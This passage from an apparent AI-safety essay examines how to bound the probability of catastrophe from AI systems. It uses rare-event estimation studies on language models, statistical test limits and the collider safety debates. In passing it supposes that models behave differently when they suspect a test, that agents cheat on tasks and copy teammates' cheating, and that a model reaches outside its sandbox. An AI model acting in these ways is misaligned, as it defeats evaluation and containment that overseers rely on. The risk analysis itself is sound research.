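*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), estimates much lower rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. But it studies a simpler event, in tiny models with one, two or four layers. The event is that a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice for the next token. Parulekar and Liu could check their estimates because earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs through the models for each of eight kinds of input.

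The method works on the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It scores each set of numbers by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest alternative. It then repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring sets, copies the rest and varies the copies, until the target token is ahead.

Across the methods compared, the spread of errors from one token to another was between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten, so a typical estimate could be off by a factor of 4 to about 1,300. Some older methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and a designer who multiplied that zero by a ratio cap would conclude that there was no risk.

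Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which errors matter more. Their method usually did better when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A designer who wants an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe should prefer overestimates to underestimates. But a method that consistently overestimates in these tests might not do so elsewhere, and Parulekar and Liu warn that their figures are diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

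The method relies on a simplified description of how the model's internal numbers normally vary. Some of the worst underestimates occurred because this description fit extreme values poorly. The program can also reach combinations of numbers that no actual text would produce.

More generally, splitting needs a score that rises as the system approaches failure. Length is ideal, because an answer must pass 5,000 tokens before it can reach 6,000. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that software tends to fail because of particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress becomes too great. If an AI system's catastrophes are like this, there may be no near misses to guide the search, in which case splitting works no better than random sampling.

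Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to whole texts in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a story short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change in a way that favours unusual stories. It then reweights the results to recover the original probabilities. They chose a small model because the method needs a lot of computation, and they expect that applying it to large commercial models will take wide collaboration.

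### Extrapolating from the worst requests

A developer who tests a thousand requests may want to know the risk from the worst of a hundred thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from the riskiest requests they have tested. For each request, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the maximum grows with the number of requests.

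On this curve, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose it is 8 among 100 requests, a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and 4 among 1,000 requests, or about 1 in 55. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 among 10,000 requests and 1 among 100,000, so the riskiest request will produce the behaviour 14 percent of the time and then 37 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 requests would therefore find no request with a risk above 2 percent, even though wider use would include one that produces the behaviour more than a third of the time.

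Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using then-current Anthropic models. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

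For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of an important word in it, rather than judging complete answers, because this took much less computation. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut and offer their own estimates instead. They used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were reliable.

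Both teams assume that requests in testing and in real use come from the same distribution. Someone who studies a model's refusals and keeps adapting the request breaks this assumption. The forecasts also assume that the curve continues beyond the tested range. Butler and Finelli's warning about aircraft software applies here too, because a formula that works for moderately rare failures may not work for extremely rare ones, and checking whether it does would require a test too long to run.

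### What a designer could do with these estimates

| Method | Rare event | Lowest rate reported with some check | Agreement with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | a harmful answer to a fixed request | about 1 in 10,000 | good for most requests, though the reference figures are rough at this level |
| Splitting, commercial models | an overlong answer to a random prompt | about 1 in 4,300 | good in four configurations with other models |
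| Splitting, tiny models | one particular next token | 1 in a billion | typical errors from a factor of 4 to about 1,300 |
| Extrapolation | the worst of 90,000 requests | 1 request in 90,000 | within a factor of ten for 86 percent of misuse forecasts |

For full-sized models, one in 10,000 is close to the lowest failure rate that direct sampling has confirmed. With a ratio cap of 100, the probability of failure could then be as high as 1 percent per use, so if the people responsible tolerate a total probability of 1 percent, they can use the system only once.

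Suppose researchers could measure a failure rate of one in a billion in a large model, as they now can in tiny ones, but with errors of up to a factor of 1,000. A cautious designer would then have to assume a rate of one in a million. The same cap of 100 would limit the probability of catastrophe to one in 10,000 per use, which allows a hundred uses. Reducing the error by some factor would help the designer as much as finding a base with a failure rate lower by the same factor.

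### Rates of lesser misbehaviour

Some less serious failures are common enough to measure with a few thousand answers. Eshra and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, produced at least 20,000 tokens in response to about 1.3 percent of their random prompts. In nearly all of these cases, the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the rate was about 1 in 3,000.

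If GPT-5.4 were the base distribution, with its rate of 1.3 percent, a ratio cap of 10 would allow the behaviour on up to 13 percent of such prompts. A cap of 100 would set no limit, because 100 times 1.3 percent is 130 percent, and even a cap of 77 would allow the behaviour every time.

These events aren't catastrophes, so 1.3 percent isn't the base rate that the reply needs. A lesser failure matters more if it is a step towards a catastrophe. Suppose that a model reaches outside its sandbox, the computing environment meant to contain it, in 3 percent of uses, and that a catastrophe could happen only after this step. The base rate of catastrophe would then be 3 percent multiplied by the chance that such a step leads to catastrophe. For the base rate to be one in a billion, that chance would have to be about one in 30 million. Testing could show this only if tens of millions of such steps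 happened without a catastrophe, so a designer would need some other reason to believe it.

### Why measured rates may not carry over to real use

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another. For a language model, the test itself may count as a different environment because the model, unlike a flight-control program, might behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested.

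Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of a model and sees no failures, but the model identified 900 of them as possible tests. Only the other 100 show how it behaves otherwise. For that situation, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/100, or 3 percent. Using all 1,000 tests would incorrectly give 0.3 percent.

This calculation is pessimistic if the suspicion doesn't change what the model does, or if the suspicion is just as common in real use. A developer could check the first possibility by comparing failure rates with and without signs of suspicion. The comparison misses any suspicion the model doesn't express, and for rare failures it is also limited by the same shortage of data.

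Another problem is that agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, may copy one another's misbehaviour when they work together and see one another's work. Suppose an agent working alone cheats on one task in 1,000, but an agent that has seen a teammate get away with cheating does so half the time. If 100 such agents work together and each does one task, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one cheats unprompted, and about half of the others then follow. The average rate of cheating is about 5 percent, or 50 times the rate for an agent working alone.

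A rate measured on single agents can therefore be far too low for a group. The p in C × p × n has to be the rate under the conditions of actual use, which here include what the other agents do. A ratio cap wouldn't correct the underestimate, because it compares the constrained policy with the base in the same situation, and the base may be just as likely to cheat after seeing the same cheat accepted.

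Developers can avoid this error by treating each group as one trial, but they then get far fewer trials from the same number of agents. For example, 20,000 agents run in separate groups of 100 would provide only 200 trials. Even if no group failed, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent per group.

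## Particle colliders and the case for a probability limit

Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe by trial if the first one would kill everyone. Physicists faced this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The physicists had to rely on argument alone to defend their claim that the probability was tiny.

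### How cosmic rays limit the risk

The main fear was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine three disaster scenarios: a strangelet, a black hole, and a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues conclude in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that established physics rules out all three. For a strangelet disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, last long enough in small lumps, be negatively charged, and form in a collision far too hot for it. They repeat a comparison of this last condition to making an ice cube in a furnace.

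They also looked for evidence from nature, where cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Their calculation for the Moon has four steps.

1. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator.
2. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast and would probably break up in the lunar soil. To allow for this, divide by a million, which leaves 10^22 collisions.
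3. The Moon still exists, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is probably below 1 in 10^22 per collision.
4. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore below about 2 × 10^−11, or one in 50 billion.

This limit assumes that iron is as likely as gold to make strangelets, that lower energies are no safer than RHIC's, and that some strangelets would have survived on the Moon. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest and survive. If collisions produced only strangelets of this kind, those made on the Moon would all have shattered, and the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC is safe.

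Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms stars, and a star containing one would eventually explode much like a supernova. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this, Dar and colleagues derive a limit of 10^−19 per collision, or one in 50 million over ten years at RHIC. If strangelets consume stars slowly instead of blowing them up, the limit is a hundred times weaker.

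This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing at RHIC but decay before it could reach a new star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, describes several ways the limits could fail, though none weakens the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues concede that no purely empirical limit is fully satisfactory, and rely on the theory.

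The record of natural collisions is much longer for the collapse of empty space. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, which puts RHIC's risk of causing such a collapse at no more than 2 × 10^−36.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar case for its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe. They expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once. If black holes were stable and electrically charged, the Earth and Sun would have stopped billions of them by now. Stable neutral ones could pass through the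 Earth, but dense stars would stop them, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago. Ellis and colleagues find no basis for concern but give no probability of disaster.

### Kent's arithmetic

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but he objected to the claim that the empirical limits were reassuring by themselves. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplies each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

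| Argument and assumptions | Limit on the probability of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron is as dangerous as gold, and lower energies count | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: only nuclei as heavy as gold are dangerous, but lower energies count | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron is as dangerous as gold, but only RHIC's energies count | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
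| Moon: only nuclei as heavy as gold at RHIC's energies count | none | 6 billion |
| Stars: fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Stars: slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to proceed even if the true risk equals it. He thinks nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He says a one-in-50-million chance of killing 6 billion is at least as bad, provided that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one and that people don't prefer gambles to certain losses.

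Dar and colleagues said their limit showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But at that limit, the expected number of catastrophes in that time is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. The first version of the Brookhaven report called a limit of about one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, its authors removed such remarks and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

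De Rújula's response has some merit, since multiplying an upper limit on probability by a population gives only an upper limit on expected deaths. C × p is also only an upper limit. But if the people responsible have only an upper limit to go on, they can't assume that the actual risk is much lower.

### Probability or expected loss

The reply to the critics limits the probability of catastrophe without considering its size. By Kent's reasoning, this seems to leave out most of what matters.

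Regulators set fixed limits on probability, and Kent's argument starts from one. British guidelines from 1992 on nuclear waste sites required the annual risk of serious harm to health to stay below one in 100,000, and instructed operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. These figures applied to the most exposed group, typically a few to a few hundred people. An operator can check a design against such a limit without putting a value on a life.

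Kent extends this limit to larger disasters. If society accepts at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, then the acceptable chance of killing 6 billion is about 10^−15 per year. He then includes future generations in the death toll. With 10 billion people alive at any time, lifespans of a hundred years and another billion years on Earth, the loss is 10^17 lives, and the acceptable chance falls to about 10^−22 per year.

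This calculation has no rule for which possible consequences to include. Kent leaves out people who might live on other planets, and including them would lower the acceptable probability again. Huge benefits count too, and he concedes that collider research might lead to a discovery that saves or makes possible many future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^−15. The decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

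Philosophers have found the same difficulty in expected utility, the theory that people should choose the option with the best average outcome. Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding expectations*, calls the theory less plausible for extreme risks of low probability and "intolerably paradoxical" in cases like the St. Petersburg game. In that game, the prize doubles as its probability halves, like the harms in the earlier example, so the average prize is infinite. A limit on probability can still be applied in such cases.

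A related problem is Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an absurd threat with stakes so large that even a minute chance of its being true seems to demand obedience. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers whether similar reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. It answers that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This argument works for the pencil, but not when someone has described a specific way that acting could cause disaster and no comparable way that not acting could.

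Kent's side is strongest when the limit on probability is fixed and fairly high. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. (Hans Bethe, who worked on the theory behind the test, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.) With 6 billion people alive, that risk means 18,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. A rule that allows a one-in-a-million chance of any catastrophe treats that chance of destroying the world as no worse than the same chance of an accident that kills five people.

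The small risk to each person isn't reassuring either. Kent notes that RHIC's limit of one in 50 million is similar to a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But a collider catastrophe would kill everyone at once and leave nobody to carry on.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent is unconvinced, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that the deaths barely change the overall death rate.

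A better answer is to set a lower tolerated probability for worse catastrophes. People then consider magnitude when they choose the limits, and the reply's arithmetic works as before. The table applies Kent's scaling to a system with a ratio cap of 100 and a million uses per year.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Tolerated probability per year | Base rate needed per use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^14 |
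| 5,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10^17 |
| 6 billion | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^23 |
| 10^17, counting future people | 1 in 10^22 | 1 in 10^30 |

Limiting probability is therefore a defensible standard, but only if the limit for extinction is far below one in a million. People still have to decide on the worst class of catastrophe and its limit. Any choice will be partly arbitrary, but they can make it openly and in advance, as Kent also recommends. The drawback is that the limits in the lower rows require base rates that no trial could ever confirm, so a designer could only argue for them from theory.

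### When the safety argument may be wrong

A theoretical argument can report any probability, however small, but the argument itself may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a report's figure is really the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

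Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report rather than extraordinarily bad luck.

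Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. One chance in 1,000 is the low end of that range, so it is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds.

- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
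- *Model.* The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- *Calculation.* Studies of hospitals suggest that 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them.

The collider arguments had such problems too. Dar and colleagues' argument takes about 30 steps. If each has one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent, vastly more than the risk they report. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the physicist Frank Wilczek's early reasons for thinking that accelerators could not make black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the LHC report's authors mentioned a probability below 10^−40 in a talk.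 If the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a billion, the true probability is 10^28 times higher than that.

When the reported risk is almost zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million.

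The weak point is that the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is close to guesswork. A mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. If the chance of catastrophe after a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would only double, to two in a billion. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and one chance in 10,000 of a flawed argument. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they think assuming this without further argument is too bold. Many physicists would find 0.15 percent absurdly high, but they would need to justify a lower figure.

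#### Applying the formula to a ratio cap

The reply multiplies a base rate by a ratio cap, and either may be wrong. Suppose a designer argues that the base rate is one in a billion, sets a cap of 100 and plans 1,000 uses. If the base rate and the cap both hold, the total probability of catastrophe is at most 0.01 percent.

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument for the base rate is flawed, and that the true rate would then be one in 1,000. In that case, with a cap of 100, the constrained policy could cause a catastrophe in one use out of ten, so a catastrophe could be almost certain over 1,000 uses. The possible flaw therefore adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe, however long the system runs, because the argument is flawed either for every use or for none.

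The cap may also fail, for example because of a programming error or because copies of the system act together in a way the definition of an action doesn't cover. Nothing would then limit how often the system chooses a catastrophic action, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure could add another 0.1 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.21 percent, or 21 times the original figure.

Tightening the cap reduces the risk only if the cap works. If the true base rate after a flaw were one in a million, the flaw would add 0.01 percent with a cap of 100 and 0.001 percent with a cap of 10. A broken cap would add 0.1 percent in both cases. A designer who tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe should therefore worry more about whether the cap works than about whether it is 10 or 100.

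Ord and colleagues recommend combining several independent arguments. If two arguments for the same base rate each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million if the flaws are unrelated. They praise the LHC's safety case on black holes because its evidence from dense stars still applies if black holes don't evaporate. But independence is hard to show, as it was for separately written aircraft software. Kent observes that the cosmic-ray limits for RHIC also depend on theory, so a theoretical surprise could undermine both kinds of evidence at once.

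### What survival can show

The LHC has run for years without destroying the Earth. This may not be evidence that it is safe, because nobody would be here to notice if it had destroyed the Earth.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the problem with a supervolcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in a million years and leaves human survivors one time in ten. Of 100 planets like ours, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive on five of the other 50. Five of the 55 planets that still had people, or 9 percent, would therefore have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9 percent as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption always killed everyone, no surviving population would have one in its past, whatever the true rate.

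Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) apply this point to the collider arguments in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. If a strangelet that consumed the Moon would also have destroyed the Earth, nobody could have seen that the Moon was gone. RHIC had been running for five years when they pointed out this gap in its safety case.

To fill the gap, they look for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see very old stars. A collapse of empty space is harder to rule out this way because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. For this case they use the date the Earth formed. If such collapses were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about 9 billion years after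 the Big Bang, which would be very unlikely if collapses happened more than about once in a billion years. They put the risk from accelerators below 10^−12 per year, because natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least a thousand times as common as artificial ones.

Kent replied to an earlier version in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He points out that once a planet exists, its chance of surviving another billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. The Earth's age is therefore no evidence about the risk from asteroids or strangelets, which can destroy a planet only after it has formed. The extended version applies the age argument to the collapse of empty space, which could sterilize a region at any time, and acknowledges Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent also objects that on the most cautious assumptions natural collisions are only ten times as common as collider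 collisions, which would raise the bound to 10^−10. He doesn't consider even 10^−12 reassuringly small, since it is about a thousand times the limit he derived from radiation policy.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that a long record of survival is good evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose two theories are equally plausible at first, one on which a fatal catastrophe happens in half of all million-year periods and one on which it happens in 1 percent of them. Life survives ten such periods with probability one in 1,024 under the first theory and about 90 percent under the second, so survival should make us favour the second by more than 900 to one. Tegmark and Bostrom would answer that observers find a clean record under both theories, so the record can't distinguish them.

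The disagreement is about whether our existence is evidence of how often catastrophes happen, or only a condition for our observing anything. Thomas's view fits the usual rule that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they couldn't have had different evidence. He accepts that survivors see too few past disasters, but argues that survival is also evidence of a low rate and that the two effects cancel out. Nobody needs to settle this when other planets or stars provide evidence that both sides accept, but there is no such evidence for an AI system that could cause human extinction.

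A designer who points out that people have done a job for decades without causing human extinction is reasoning much as the physicists did. If 2 billion people have worked 250 days a year for 80 years, that makes 4 × 10^13 working days without extinction, and the 3/N rule gives a limit of about one in 13 trillion per day. With a ratio cap of 100 and a million days of use, the total probability would be below one in 100,000. But most of those days went into work that could never have caused extinction. If only 10,000 people have done the dangerous job, for 40 years, the record shrinks to 100 million days, and the same cap and days of use give no limit. If Thomas is wrong, even these figures are too optimistic.

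### Catastrophes that people cause

The longest records cover only natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been above one in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million.

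They find that observer selection changes this limit very little in most of their models. If extinction had been very likely each year, the few populations that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would have found only a short history of survival. The bias from observer selection becomes severe only if science always takes almost exactly the same long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

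Neither this limit nor Tegmark and Bostrom's covers dangers that arise from new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without causing human extinction. By the 3/N rule, that record excludes only yearly extinction rates above about 4 percent, which is more than 500 times the limit for all natural causes combined.

People have to rely largely on expert judgement about new technologies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed estimates. The paper argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should act. It also rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging, because the claimed probabilities of an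 AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

In the reply, the ratio cap depends on the base rate, so experts who disagree about the rate will also disagree about the cap. In the earlier example with a million uses and a tolerated probability of 1 percent, a base rate of one in a billion allowed a ratio cap of 10. If another expert puts the rate at one in ten million, no cap is low enough, because the probability of catastrophe would exceed 1 percent even with the unchanged base distribution.
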